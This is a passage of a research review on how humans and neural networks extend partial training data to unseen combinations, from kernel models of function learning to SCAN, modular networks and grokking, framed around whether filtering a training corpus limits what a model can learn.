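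Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues (2009) showed in *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* that rules and similarity can be two descriptions of the same calculation. A Gaussian process assigns probabilities to functions. Its main component is a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how closely the function's values at x and x′ are expected to vary together. When the kernel is the measure of similarity, predictions are calculated as in the worked example with two parts, except that the variance of the expected noise replaces the penalty r. Expecting noisier data therefore has the same effect on a learner's predictions as a stronger penalty.

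The kernel determines how the learner extrapolates. The radial basis kernel, θ² exp(−(x − x′)²/2l²), makes similarity fade with distance at a rate set by l. Far from the data, every similarity is close to zero, so the prediction returns to a default value. A linear kernel, (x − c)(x′ − c), extrapolates along a straight line. A periodic kernel treats inputs as similar when they are a whole number of cycles apart, so its predictions repeat.

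Adding or multiplying two kernels gives another valid kernel. A sum describes a function made of two independent parts, such as a steady trend plus a seasonal cycle. A product can describe parts that modify each other. For example, a periodic kernel multiplied by a radial one gives a wave whose shape changes gradually.

Suppose a learner sees the values 0, 4, 2 and 6 at x = 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The straight line that best fits these points gives 7 at x = 2 and 8.6 at x = 2.5. A learner that combines a linear kernel with a periodic kernel, with a cycle of length 1, can separate the same data into a trend that rises by 2 per cycle and a repeating zigzag, which gives 4 and 8 instead. The training data don't include the third cycle, but the trend and the zigzag together determine it. A learner with the right building blocks could therefore reconstruct a withheld stretch of a function without any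 examples from it.

### Whether people prefer compositional continuations

In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (2016), Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues tested whether people extrapolate with combined kernels like these. They allowed sums and products of up to three different kernels, chosen from linear, periodic and radial ones. They compared these mainly with a spectral mixture kernel, which can approximate many patterns by blending waves of many frequencies but has no separate part for a trend.

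In the first experiment, 52 people each saw 20 curves generated by combined kernels. The curves ran from 0 to 7, and people chose among three continuations up to 10. They chose the compositional continuation 69 percent of the time, the spectral mixture 17 percent and the radial basis kernel 14 percent, compared with 33 percent each for random choice. In the second experiment, 65 people chose between two continuations of curves generated by the spectral mixture, and they still chose the compositional one 68 percent of the time. Both differences are large, but the significance tests appear to treat each person's 20 choices as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the results.

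The second result is more informative for data curation. Where data are missing, a strong bias produces the same kind of answer whether or not it fits the true function. People's preference for compositional continuations would help them recover a withheld function made of simple parts but mislead them about one that was not.

Schulz and colleagues also asked 36 people to draw the missing parts of 50 functions, since choosing among ready-made curves is easier than producing one. In gaps between the data, the combined and radial kernels predicted the drawings about equally well, with average distances from the drawn curves of 58 and 56. Beyond the data, the distances were 84 for the combined kernels, 98 for the radial kernel and 110 for the spectral mixture. As with the students who learned the quadratic curve, the bias was clear only in extrapolation.

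The number of points in the drawing task varied between 100 and 200, and the variance of the noise between 0 and 25, but the published distances are averages over all these settings, so we can't tell from them whether noise weakens the preference for compositional continuations. In another experiment, 50 people rated how well they could predict each of 40 functions after seeing 50 to 100 points. They rated compositional functions as more predictable than others with similar statistics, and the difference grew slightly with the number of points. The participants only rated their confidence and didn't have to make the predictions.

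### A preference for simple functions

Lucas and colleagues express people's preferences as prior probabilities, or how plausible each kind of function is before people see any data. Their fullest model gives rising lines, falling lines, quadratic curves and other smooth curves prior probabilities in the ratio 8:1:0.1:0.01. The data must therefore be more than 80 times as probable under a quadratic curve as under a rising line for the curve to be the more probable explanation.

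A few examples can reverse such a preference, because evidence from separate examples multiplies. If each new point is three times as probable under the curve as under the line, and these are the only two candidates, the probability of the curve can rise from about 10 percent after two points to about 90 percent after six. Those four extra examples change most of the prediction far outside the training range. The calculation contains no true threshold, but a developer who compared only a few datasets could easily mistake the change for one. Individual people may switch even more sharply. Byun (1995), in *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found evidence that learners change hypotheses abruptly from one trial to the next.

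Bayesian inference can favour simple functions even when the prior does not. A flexible family of functions can produce many different datasets, so it gives each one a lower probability. If the linear and quadratic families start out equally plausible and fit the data equally well, Bayesian inference therefore favours the linear family. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest adequate explanation.

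Narain, Smeets and colleagues (2014), in *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle*, looked for the same preference in people. Participants fired at a briefly shown target whose horizontal position determined when it would appear. In the main experiment, which included 28 people in the analysis, the researchers changed this relationship twice without warning, switching among constant, linear and quadratic functions. People adopted simpler functions faster than complex ones. This result is unlikely to be an artefact of the analysis, because the same analysis of a simulated player who always knew the correct function made complex functions appear to be adopted sooner. However, each group had only six to eight people.

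In a smaller experiment, six people saw only separate stretches of a line, a quadratic curve and a cubic curve during training, and later tried to pick out each one from a sheet of 16 graphs. All six identified the line and the quadratic, but none identified the cubic. Four chose a rising line instead, and two chose a flat one. Narain and colleagues suspect that the training stretches showed too little of the cubic's shape. Six people are too few to settle the question, but the results match what a simplicity bias predicts, which is that gaps in the data make a complicated function harder to recognize than a simple one.

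### How the arrangement of examples changes what people can combine

Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, studied combinations of features instead of curves. Each cue was one of five shapes in one of five colours, and participants learned where in a circular arena to find the treasure for each cue. In the grid version, colour might determine the horizontal position and shape the vertical one. In the polar version, one feature determined the distance from the centre and the other the angle. In each of 14 rounds, participants received feedback on nine of the 25 cues and none on the other 16.

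A participant counted as generalizing if, in the last seven rounds, their answers on the 16 cues fitted the correct locations better than random placement would. Of the 478 people who adequately learned the nine training cues, 72 percent generalized, compared with 11 percent of standard neural networks trained on the same cues. Counting all 127 people excluded for poor training performance as failures would lower the human share to 57 percent.

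The choice of the nine cues had a large effect. In the aligned condition, the cues formed the central row and column of the table of colours and shapes, so participants saw one colour in every shape and one shape in every colour. In the misaligned condition, they formed the two diagonals. Both sets covered 36 percent of the combinations and included every colour and every shape. In the grid version, about three quarters of people generalized after aligned training and about a third after misaligned training. In the polar version, 84 percent generalized after aligned training and 70 percent after misaligned training. That difference could be due to chance on this measure, though average performance was also higher after aligned training.

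Part of the explanation may be that the central row and column determine more of the missing locations than the diagonals do. If a location is the sum of a contribution from the colour and one from the shape, the central row and column determine all 16 missing locations, by the same addition and subtraction as in the worked example with two parts. The diagonals determine none of them, because they divide the colours and shapes into three groups that never mix in training, and nothing in the data relates one group to another. A learner trained on the diagonals can still succeed, but only by also assuming that each feature controls a single coordinate. The share of combinations covered in training is therefore a poor guide to what a learner can reconstruct.

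A second experiment varied only the order of the examples. All participants trained on one row and one column, but some saw the whole row and then the whole column (or the reverse), while others saw the nine cues in random order. In the grid version, 81 percent generalized with the blocked order and 60 percent with the random order. In the polar version, 92 and 80 percent did, again a marginal difference. The examples and their frequencies were identical in both conditions, so the change in the data, e as defined in the introduction, was zero.

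Dekker and colleagues suggest that blocking helps people attend to one feature at a time. To test this idea, they built networks in which a connection opens only if an input feature and an output tend to change together from one trial to the next. Of these networks, 69 percent generalized by the same criterion. They also reproduced most of the effects of alignment and order, although in the misaligned polar condition they did far worse than people.

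The totals overstate the difference between people and standard networks. In the first experiment, no standard network generalized after aligned training in either version. After misaligned training in the grid version, however, 24 of 61 networks generalized, compared with 21 of 61 people. An arrangement that makes a combination harder for people to reach may therefore make it easier for a network, so a developer could not rely on human intuition about which examples to remove.

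### Composing two operations

In Dekker's task, the two parts of a cue contribute separately to the answer. Zhou, Lake and Williams (2024), in *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines*, studied operations that interact, so that the result depends on their order. Their 117 participants watched cartoon cars pass through factory units, each of which made one change to any car that met its condition. After seeing nine examples for each of three units, participants had to build the car that would emerge from two units in a row. They had seen no examples of two units together and received no feedback on these answers.

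Linguists distinguish four ways in which the first operation can affect the second. The examples below use a unit that adds a window to a car that has none, a unit that paints an existing window, and a unit that removes the window.

| Interaction | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Add a window, then paint it. The first step makes the second possible. | 85.8% |
| Counter-feeding | Try to paint a missing window, then add one. The window stays unpainted. | 86.3% |
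| Bleeding | Remove the window, then try to paint it. The first step makes the second impossible. | 86.3% |
| Counter-bleeding | Paint the window, then remove it. Both steps take effect. | 88.8% |

Overall accuracy was 86.8 percent, with no significant differences among the four types. On single units, participants scored 95.4 percent. If they had carried out each of two operations with that reliability, accuracy would have been about 91 percent, only about 4 points higher than it was. In most errors, participants applied only one of the operations or reversed their order. The participants had passed a screening test and could look at the single-unit examples throughout, which probably raised their scores. Still, a short lesson on each part was enough for most of them to produce combinations that the lesson had left out.

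### What people bring to the experiment

These experiments show that a learner's bias can fill gaps in the data, sometimes very reliably. They cannot show that the few examples in the experiment were enough by themselves, because adults have already learned from a lifetime of other data. Byun found that people fell back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well. For example, someone who already believes that larger doses have larger effects can use that belief to predict the effects of doses that the experimenter withheld.

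Dekker and colleagues checked for such prior assumptions by asking participants to arrange the 25 cues by similarity before training. More than half made a grid, and these people later did better on the grid task. But prior assumptions do not explain all the results. Only eight of 476 people made a polar arrangement, yet participants generalized more often in the polar version (82 percent) than in the grid version (62 percent). Aligned and blocked training also still helped the people who had made a grid.

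Researchers have a record of a network's earlier training, which they lack for a person. In *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation*, Segert and Cohen (2021) first showed a network 500,000 unlabelled curves, half of them built from combined kernels like those of Schulz and colleagues. After three labelled examples of each kind, the network chose the correct continuation of a curve 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 300 examples, it chose correctly 81 percent of the time. The earlier training on other curves had supplied some of the information missing from the labelled examples.

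Zhou and colleagues gave a transformer comparable experience with their car task through meta-learning, or training on many small tasks so that the network learns how to learn new ones. In each of 50,000 practice tasks, the network saw examples of two operations and had to give their results, singly and in combination. It reached 97.9 percent accuracy on operations it had never encountered. On a subset of the trials given to people, it scored 81.9 percent, while people scored 85.7 percent. Further training on human answers and on artificial errors like those people make raised its score to 88.6 percent.

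The network's practice tasks did not include the operations used in the test, but they trained it to combine many others. A model is in much the same position when a developer removes one dangerous combination from its training corpus, because the remaining text still gives it plenty of practice at combining other things.

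## Experiments on networks trained with some combinations held out

A network trained to combine some operations can often combine others, as Zhou and colleagues found with their car task. To measure how much of this training a network needs, researchers invent a task with a known set of parts, train the network on some of the combinations and test it on the rest. These experiments are data curation under ideal conditions, because the researchers have a complete list of the combinations and can remove any of them completely from the training data.

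### Early failures and a remedy

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known task of this kind, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. They tested recurrent networks, which process one word at a time and dominated machine translation in those years. After training on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best network carried out 99.8 percent of the rest correctly.

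The networks did far worse when the held-out commands had something in common. In one experiment, the training data contained "jump" only as a one-word command, along with every kind of combination for "walk", "run" and "look". The best network got 1.2 percent of the combined "jump" commands right. But when Lake and Baroni removed the combined "turn left" commands in the same way, the best network still got 90.3 percent of them right. This is probably because the action of turning left is also part of the answers to commands such as "walk left", so it appeared in many contexts during training, whereas the jumping action appeared only in the answer to "jump". A filter that searched the commands for "turn left" could therefore have found every match and still done little to keep the network from learning to carry out those commands.

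Lake and Baroni then put a few combined "jump" commands back into the training data. With 8 different ones, the network got 38.3 percent of the others right, with 16 it got 77.8 percent, and with 32 it got 88.4 percent. Commands with "jump" made up about a tenth of the training trials in every case, so the improvement came from the variety of commands, not their frequency.

Length was another obstacle. After training on all the commands that need up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8 percent of the commands that need more actions right. Telling it how many actions to produce raised this to 60.2 percent, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

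The failure on "jump" depended on the training method. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer by meta-learning. They changed the meanings of the words from one practice task to the next, so the transformer had to work them out from a few examples each time. Its error rate on combined "jump" commands was 0.22 percent, compared with 99.27 percent for a transformer with ordinary training, but its error rate on the longer commands was still 100 percent. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning helps only when a new task resembles the practice tasks. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success with combinations of colours and animals. Its network also did better with blocked training, as people did in Dekker and colleagues' experiment.

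Ordinary text gives a language model plenty of practice at working out new words from context, so the 2017 failures are weak evidence that a model trained on a filtered corpus could not use a term it had seen only in isolation.

### Combining functions with and without intermediate steps

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, gave transformers a string of six symbols and the names of five functions to apply to it in order. Each function replaced every symbol according to a fixed table, for example every a with d and every b with a. Each of the five steps had its own four functions, plus the option of leaving the string unchanged. This makes 21 different functions and 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 possible sequences of functions.

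A transformer trained on 30 to 100 of these sequences, or 1 to 3 percent of them, could carry out all 3,125 almost perfectly if it wrote out the string after each function. A transformer trained on the 21 functions only one at a time did not learn to combine them, but adding about ten real combinations to its training data was enough. Recurrent networks failed on the same data, so the transformer's design also contributed.

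When the transformer instead had to give the final string at once, it failed on new sequences even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the order of the network's layers. To apply function F and then function G in a single pass, the network must compute F in an earlier layer than G. A network that has learned them in that order can't apply G first unless it has a second copy of one of them. When it writes out the intermediate strings, it can reuse the same layers for each step. The transformer could answer directly for pairs in which one function replaced symbols and the other rearranged them, perhaps because these operations affect separate features of the string. After training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs, it could handle the rest.

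A model's capability limits therefore depend on more than which combinations its training data covers. If two corpora contain the same combinations, a model might learn to extend them from the corpus with worked solutions but not from the one with only final answers. A filter that screens for forbidden subjects would not normally flag worked solutions to permitted problems.

The order of functions in training also mattered. Allowing any of the 21 functions at any position gives about 4.1 million sequences. Networks that had always seen each function in its usual position did not learn to use it elsewhere. Adding 100 sequences with functions out of position led to partial success, which declined as more functions were out of position. No training set that Ramesh and colleagues tried gave full success on all 4.1 million sequences.

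### More tasks and larger networks

In SCAN and the Ramesh study, the researchers mostly changed the training data. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, varied both the data and the size of the network. Their tasks combine up to K modules from a stock of M. Each module is a table of random weights, and the correct output for an input x is

output = readout × ReLU(z<sub>1</sub>Θ<sub>1</sub>x + z<sub>2</sub>Θ<sub>2</sub>x + …)

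where Θ<sub>1</sub>, Θ<sub>2</sub> and so on are the chosen modules, each z is a strength between 0.5 and 1, and the readout is a fixed table of weights that all tasks share. The ReLU comes after the sum, so the modules interact and their effects on the output don't simply add up. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, before counting the different strengths.

The learner was an ordinary network of fully connected layers that received x and a description of the task. Redhardt and colleagues counted it as successful if its predictions explained more than 95 percent of the variation in the correct outputs on held-out tasks. Holding out a smaller share of the tasks made success more likely, as did increasing M or K. The number of training tasks the network needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so a smaller share was enough in larger families. Transformers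 needed fewer training tasks than the simpler networks.

Given enough data, larger networks also did better, whether they had wider layers or more layers. This is surprising because a larger network has more room to memorize its training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how many units each solution needs. The number needed to memorize every task grows exponentially with K, but they prove that a network can approximate the general rule with a number that grows only in proportion to M. Going from 16 modules to 32, for example, increases the number of possible triples from 560 to 4,960, but the general rule needs at most about twice as many units. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training will produce it.

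The form of the task description made little difference. With 16 modules combined up to three at a time, networks explained at least 95 percent of the variation on held-out tasks for all six forms, including instructions in words and a handful of solved examples. So a developer can't assume that a model will fail to combine two abilities just because a request describes them in an unusual way.

#### What the training tasks must include

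These results depend on every module appearing somewhere in training and on the modules being connected, meaning that no group of them appears only with its own members. The modules in Dekker and colleagues' diagonal training sets would not be connected, because their groups of colours and shapes never mix. If the answer is a colour value plus a shape value, adding 1 to each colour value in one group and subtracting 1 from each of its shape values leaves every training answer unchanged but changes the answers for pairs that combine a colour from one group with a shape from another.

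Networks generalized worse when Redhardt and colleagues violated either condition, by leaving one module out of training or by splitting the modules into two separate groups. They generalized well when every training task included at least one of a few very common modules. The most informative test for data curation barely met both conditions, because some modules were rare and each of these generally appeared in a single combination. Performance on held-out tasks dropped noticeably in this test. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can simply memorize a module that appears only a few times in training.

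This is good news for a developer worried about leakage, because the network did not gain full use of an excluded part from a trace of it in the training data. However, the experiment did not test two, five or ten combinations for each rare module, so it does not show how much leakage such a limit could withstand.

Redhardt and colleagues also trained a linear model to identify, from a network's internal activity, which modules a task contained. The more accurate the linear model was, the better the network did on new combinations. They found the same correlation in four released image generators, which succeeded more often at combining concepts when those concepts were easy to identify from the generator's internal activity. A developer might be able to use this measurement to look for combinations that a model is close to mastering, although a correlation does not show that the measurement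 would give a reliable warning.

### How long the training examples must be

Combinations can also be new because they are longer than any in training. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) ask how long training examples must be to determine what a learner does at every greater length. The answer depends on what the learner uses to decide its next step. If it uses a symbol's position, every longer input contains positions that did not appear in training. They prove that in this case, for any training length, there is another learner that behaves identically on all the training inputs but gives a different answer on some longer input.

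A learner can avoid this problem by using only information that takes a few fixed values, such as whether two symbols match. To reverse a string of zeros and ones, it must track whether it is reading or answering, which symbol it is reading, and which symbol it has just retrieved from memory. He and Wu count eight such situations, all of which occur in strings of at most two symbols. They use N* for the input length by which all of a procedure's situations have occurred, and training only on inputs shorter than N* cannot determine the procedure.

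The experiment used a network attached to a purpose-built memory containing counters that run in cycles. The network can move the counters but cannot read their values. It can only retrieve what it recorded the last time a counter had its current value. The test strings had 41 to 500 symbols.

| Task | N* | Result on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 2 | Every run succeeded after training on up to 5 symbols |
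| Write every second symbol, then the rest | 5 | Two of three runs succeeded after training on up to 10 symbols, and all three after 20 |
| Add binary numbers | 9 | Failed after training on up to 10 symbols, nearly exact after 20 |
| Evaluate sums and products modulo five | 15 | Succeeded after training on up to 20 symbols |

All 72 runs in this experiment fitted their training data, but none of the 21 that trained on strings shorter than N* succeeded on longer ones. Binary addition shows that training on strings as long as N* may not be enough. After training on sums of up to ten symbols, the network had learned a rule that matched addition on the sums in its training data but produced errors on longer ones, most often in the highest digits. After training on sums of up to twenty symbols, it correctly added 99.2 to 100 percent of pairs of hundred-digit binary numbers. The networks that had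 learned reversal from five symbols could reverse strings of a million symbols when given larger counters, with no further training.

These thresholds apply to He and Wu's machine. He and Wu also trained ordinary small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols, and 19 runs fitted the training data, but none succeeded on longer strings. One transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but did no better than chance by length 50. A limit on length can therefore hold for one design and fail completely for another trained on the same data.

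He and Wu also found a way to predict such failures from short inputs. They gave some networks the number of the current step and shifted that number during a test. On the modular arithmetic task, the shift changed 33 to 55 percent of the answers, and the same networks scored 29 to 67 percent at length 500. On reversal and two other tasks that require memory, the shift changed at most 0.05 percent of the answers, and those networks made no errors at length 500. Accuracy on the training lengths did not predict which networks would fail.

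The design of a network also affects whether it keeps following one rule when the input has already broken another. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained networks on strings that obey two rules, then had them complete strings that already broke one. In one case, every training string began with b and contained an even number of a's, while the test strings began with a. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, kept the number of a's even in 86 percent of its completions. Transformers did so in 45 percent, slightly below chance, although their average loss on ordinary test strings was almost the same as the LSTM's. On more complex languages, such as nested brackets, transformers did best.

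### Learning functions from examples in the prompt

Training data also limit which functions a model can learn from examples in its prompt. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs, each sequence generated by a different function. When half the functions were straight lines and half were waves, the transformer identified the kind of function from a few examples and predicted both kinds well.

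The transformer could not combine lines and waves. Given examples from the sum of a line and a wave, it predicted reasonably well if one of the two dominated, but erratically if both contributed substantially. It also had trouble with very rare functions. The waves in training had an average frequency of 1, and at most about 100 of the billion sequences had a frequency above 5 or below 0.01. The transformer coped with moderately unusual frequencies, but its predictions broke down at the extremes. The few rare examples were evidently not enough to teach it those waves, although most of these examples were probably close to the edge of the familiar range.

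Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that a small change in the training data can overcome the first of these limits. They trained two transformers on four basic waves. One also trained on a fifth wave, and the other on the sum of two of the four. The transformer trained on the sum was much better at sums it had never seen. After 30 to 39 examples in the prompt, its squared error on the sum of all four waves was 0.0007, compared with 0.18 for the other transformer. It also did better on four of the five unseen sums of two waves, and both transformers did well on the remaining one.

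Products were harder. Without any products in training, the transformer did no better than random guessing on the product of all four waves, with an error of about 0.05. Training on one product of two waves reduced the error to 0.010, and training on four such products reduced it only to 0.007. Examples of combining were still necessary when training started from Llama 3, a language model with extensive pretraining. In further language-model experiments on translation and calling software tools, mixing combined tasks into the training data also improved performance on unseen tasks.

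Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many different training tasks a transformer needs before it can solve new ones. Each task was a list of eight hidden weights. The prompt showed up to 16 inputs with their outputs, and each output was a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus noise. The researchers varied M, the number of different lists of weights in training, and generated fresh inputs and noise for every sequence.

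A transformer can do well in training by treating the M lists as the only possibilities. The best way to do this is to average them, weighting each list in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is its total squared error on the examples in the prompt and σ² is the noise variance. With the usual variance of 0.25, a list whose E is 1 higher than another's gets about a seventh as much weight. This method fails on new lists, but ridge regression, which estimates the eight numbers from the prompt, works for any list.

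With up to about 64 training lists, the transformers behaved as if only those lists existed. With more, their error on new lists fell gradually towards that of ridge regression. The effect of longer training changed abruptly at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Below it, more training on the same lists moved the transformers towards the averaging method, and above it, towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues infer that the gradual fall in error would become a sudden drop if training continued long enough.

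A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, and a larger network raised it. The effect of size is compatible with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that larger networks help when the data are sufficient, because Raventós and colleagues measured how much diversity is sufficient. A larger network may need more diversity before it stops memorizing and still do better once it has that diversity.

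### Gradual or abrupt

Some of the abruptness can come from the scoring, as in the ten-step task in the introduction. Lake and Baroni also trained their network on small random samples of the SCAN commands. The last column of the table shows the accuracy per action that would produce the same scores if every command needed ten actions and errors were independent.

| Share of commands in training | Commands entirely right | Implied accuracy per action |
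|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 74% |
| 2% | 54% | 94% |
| 4% | 93% | 99% |

The number of correct commands rises more than tenfold between the first two rows, but the implied accuracy per action rises much less. Real errors are not independent, so the last column is only a rough guide.

Scoring does not explain every steep rise. Ramesh and colleagues measured accuracy symbol by symbol, and ten combinations still made the difference between failure and success. Zhang and colleagues measured squared error, which has no pass threshold, and it fell by a factor of more than 250 after one sum was added to the training data. In both cases, the steepest improvement came with the first few examples of any combination. The first 16 commands with "jump" also brought much more improvement than the next 16. These curves are steep near zero and then flatten, so results from a training set with no combinations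 are a poor guide to results from one with a few.

However, some of these changes are not small by the definition in the introduction. Zhang and colleagues replaced one of five kinds of function, which is far more than a trace of leakage. The changes were only traces in the experiments with extreme frequencies and with modules that appeared in one combination, and their effects were much weaker. In those cases the part itself was rare, whereas the networks that improved quickly had already learned the parts well and lacked only examples of how to combine them. Filtering out a part therefore seems more robust to leakage than filtering out a combination of familiar parts. This comparison is across different tasks and networks, though, and none of these experiments varied both kinds of leakage.

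The kernel theory predicts gradual improvement on additive tasks and sudden reversals when a shortcut stops working. The experiments suggest that how sudden the change is can also depend on how long training lasts. If Raventós and colleagues are right, a developer could see a gradual change in short trial runs and a much sharper one in the full run, even with the same variety of tasks.

### What synthetic tasks cannot show about natural text

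In a synthetic task, coverage is the fraction of possible combinations that appear in training. It can't be calculated this way for a web corpus, because nobody has a list of all the skills and combinations in one, and it is not obvious where one skill ends and another begins. Redhardt and colleagues point out that the process that generates real data is mostly unknown, so it remains an open question which training distributions support new combinations. Yadlowsky and colleagues say it is unclear what a mixture of two kinds of task would even mean in natural language. They tried to repeat their experiment with numbers turned into tokens, as in a language model, but could not get the network to learn the task.

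Completely removing a combination from the training data is also much easier in an invented language. SCAN has one word for jumping, so deleting the combined "jump" commands removes all direct evidence of how that word combines. In ordinary text, the same idea appears under several names, in paraphrases and in descriptions that never name it. The result with "turn left" suggests that such indirect evidence can be enough for a network to learn the held-out combinations.

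A small translation experiment by Lake and Baroni used more natural text. They trained a network on about 10,000 pairs of English and French sentences, plus 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", a sentence with an invented adjective, paired with its French translation. The network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy", but all eight of the corresponding sentences with "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data. Variety again mattered more than repetition, but the network was a small recurrent one trained on no other text.

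Most of the networks also started from random weights and learned a single family of tasks, so unlike a language model, they had not been trained to combine other things. The numbers from synthetic tasks, such as ten combinations or 4 percent of commands, therefore cannot serve as safety margins for a real corpus.

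## Experiments that vary noise, regularization and random seed

Two training runs on the same data can produce models with different abilities. To measure the difference, researchers keep the data fixed, or nearly so, and vary the noise, the penalty on the weights, the starting weights or the random seed. In most of these experiments, the size of the change in the data, e, is zero.

### Meaningless words in the training prompts

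In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN, which combine basic actions ("walk"), modifiers ("twice") and connectors ("then"). The training commands contained at most two actions, and the test commands 5 to 12. In one experiment, they inserted up to 15 meaningless words such as "foo" at random places in the training prompts but left the correct answers unchanged. Accuracy on the test commands, which had no such words, fell from about 47 percent when the training prompts had no noise words to about 42 percent when they had 15.

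To see what the noise had changed inside the networks, An and Du measured what they call homomorphism error. For a modifier m and an expression x, it is the average squared distance between

Φ(m(x)) and T<sub>m</sub>(Φ(x))

where Φ is the activity in one layer of the network and T<sub>m</sub> is a single transformation fitted to that modifier. If the network represents "twice" in the same way whatever it applies to, one transformation can turn "jump" into "jump twice" and "walk" into "walk twice", and the error is small. If the network has stored each combination separately, no single transformation fits and the error is large. With 15 noise words, the error for modifiers rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, while a similar error for connectors barely changed.

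Accuracy fell as the modifier error rose, and a curve fitted to the averages at the 16 noise levels accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73). But accuracy varied by only about five percentage points, and it is easy to fit a curve to 16 averages. Like the correlation that Redhardt and colleagues found, this result does not show that a developer could rely on the measurement as a warning.

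An and Du also varied coverage. Networks trained only on single-action commands got 35 to 47 percent of the test commands right, depending on the length of the test command, compared with 40 to 60 percent for networks whose training data also included commands with two or more actions. An and Du call this a threshold, because going from two actions to four made little further difference. However, a single-action command can't contain a connector, so adding two-action commands introduced a whole operation, which is not a small change in the data. Network depth made little difference, even between one layer and ten.

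Adding the modifier error to the training loss as a penalty improved accuracy modestly under noise (p = 0.023, with five seeds). It is hard to say why, because the penalty's target is the average of the transformation's two input vectors, and a transformation could learn to compute that average for any network, compositional or not.

### Noise inside the network

Noise can also enter the activity of the network's own units. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, took this idea from neurons in the brain, whose firing varies more when they fire faster. During training they added random noise to each hidden unit, with variance

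σ² × |h|<sup>α</sup>

where h is the unit's activity and σ sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 the noise is equally strong everywhere, and with α = 1 its variance grows in proportion to activity, as in a Poisson process.

The networks had four inputs and four outputs, and each output depended on only one input. A network can solve this task with four separate channels, or modules, but it can also mix the inputs and separate them again in later layers. Networks without noise, or with α = 0, mixed the inputs, while those with α = 1 or α = 2 developed modules.

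In a network with one hidden layer, the noise increases the expected squared error by

σ² × sum over connections of (outgoing weight)² × |h|<sup>α</sup>

For a unit with activity 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, the increase is 4σ² when α is 0, 12σ² when α is 1, and 36σ² when α is 2. When α is 0, the increase does not depend on activity and is just the usual penalty on squared weights, which is as low for a network that mixes its inputs as for one that does not. When α is positive, any activity that a unit passes on adds noise, so the increase is smaller if units keep irrelevant inputs out. Qian and colleagues then used this expression as a penalty in networks without noise, and modules appeared again. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units at each training step, also produced modules, because switching off a more active unit causes a larger disturbance.

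Too much noise worsened the fit to the data. Modules appeared only when there were enough training examples, and the number needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

Qian and colleagues tested composition on other networks, which had separate channels from the start and trained with only weight decay, a technique that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. So they did not show directly that networks made modular by noise compose better. They compared these networks with fully connected ones of the same size, and with "bottleneck" networks that mix the inputs in the first layer but otherwise resemble the modular ones. The task was to learn the bell-shaped function

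f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

inside a circle of radius 1. The training data included only points where x₁ and x₂ had the same sign, which is half the circle. The modular networks were nearly as accurate on the withheld half as on the training half, while both other kinds were much worse there. The exponent is a sum of one term for each input, and the training half contains every value of each input, so each channel could learn its own term completely. The modular networks had the same advantage on functions built from random waves, with randomly chosen patches withheld.

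Qian and colleagues also tested different splits by widening the training region from a thin wedge to the full circle. The modular networks recovered the whole function once the region covered half the circle. The other two kinds of network improved gradually and came close only when the region covered almost the whole circle. Withholding half the data would therefore limit those two designs but not the modular one.

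These comparisons use the average of the middle ten of 20 runs, leaving out the five best and the five worst. In two or three of the 20, the modular network found a different function, which fitted the training half equally well but had a ridge in the withheld half. Leaving such runs out gives a fair picture of typical behaviour, but they matter for judging how reliably a dataset leads to a given result.

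### Generalization that comes late

A network can also acquire an ability long after its training score has stopped improving. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Power and colleagues documented this delayed generalization, known as grokking, in 2022. Their networks learned modular arithmetic, which works like the hours on a clock (modulo 12, 9 + 5 is 2). The networks memorized the sums in the training data but failed on all others for a long time, until their accuracy on new sums suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent.

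Weight decay largely determines the length of the delay. Many sets of weights fit the training sums, and those that memorize them are larger than those that implement the general rule. At each step weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, so it slowly moves the network from the first kind of solution towards the second. Truong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and up to a constant factor, the delay is

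(1/ηλ) × ln(S<sub>memorizing</sub> / S<sub>generalizing</sub>)

where S is the sum of the squared weights. The ratio of the two sums was between 7.5 and 28.5 in their experiments. If ηλ is 0.001, a ratio of 7.5 gives about 2,000 steps, and weight decay a tenth as strong gives 20,000.

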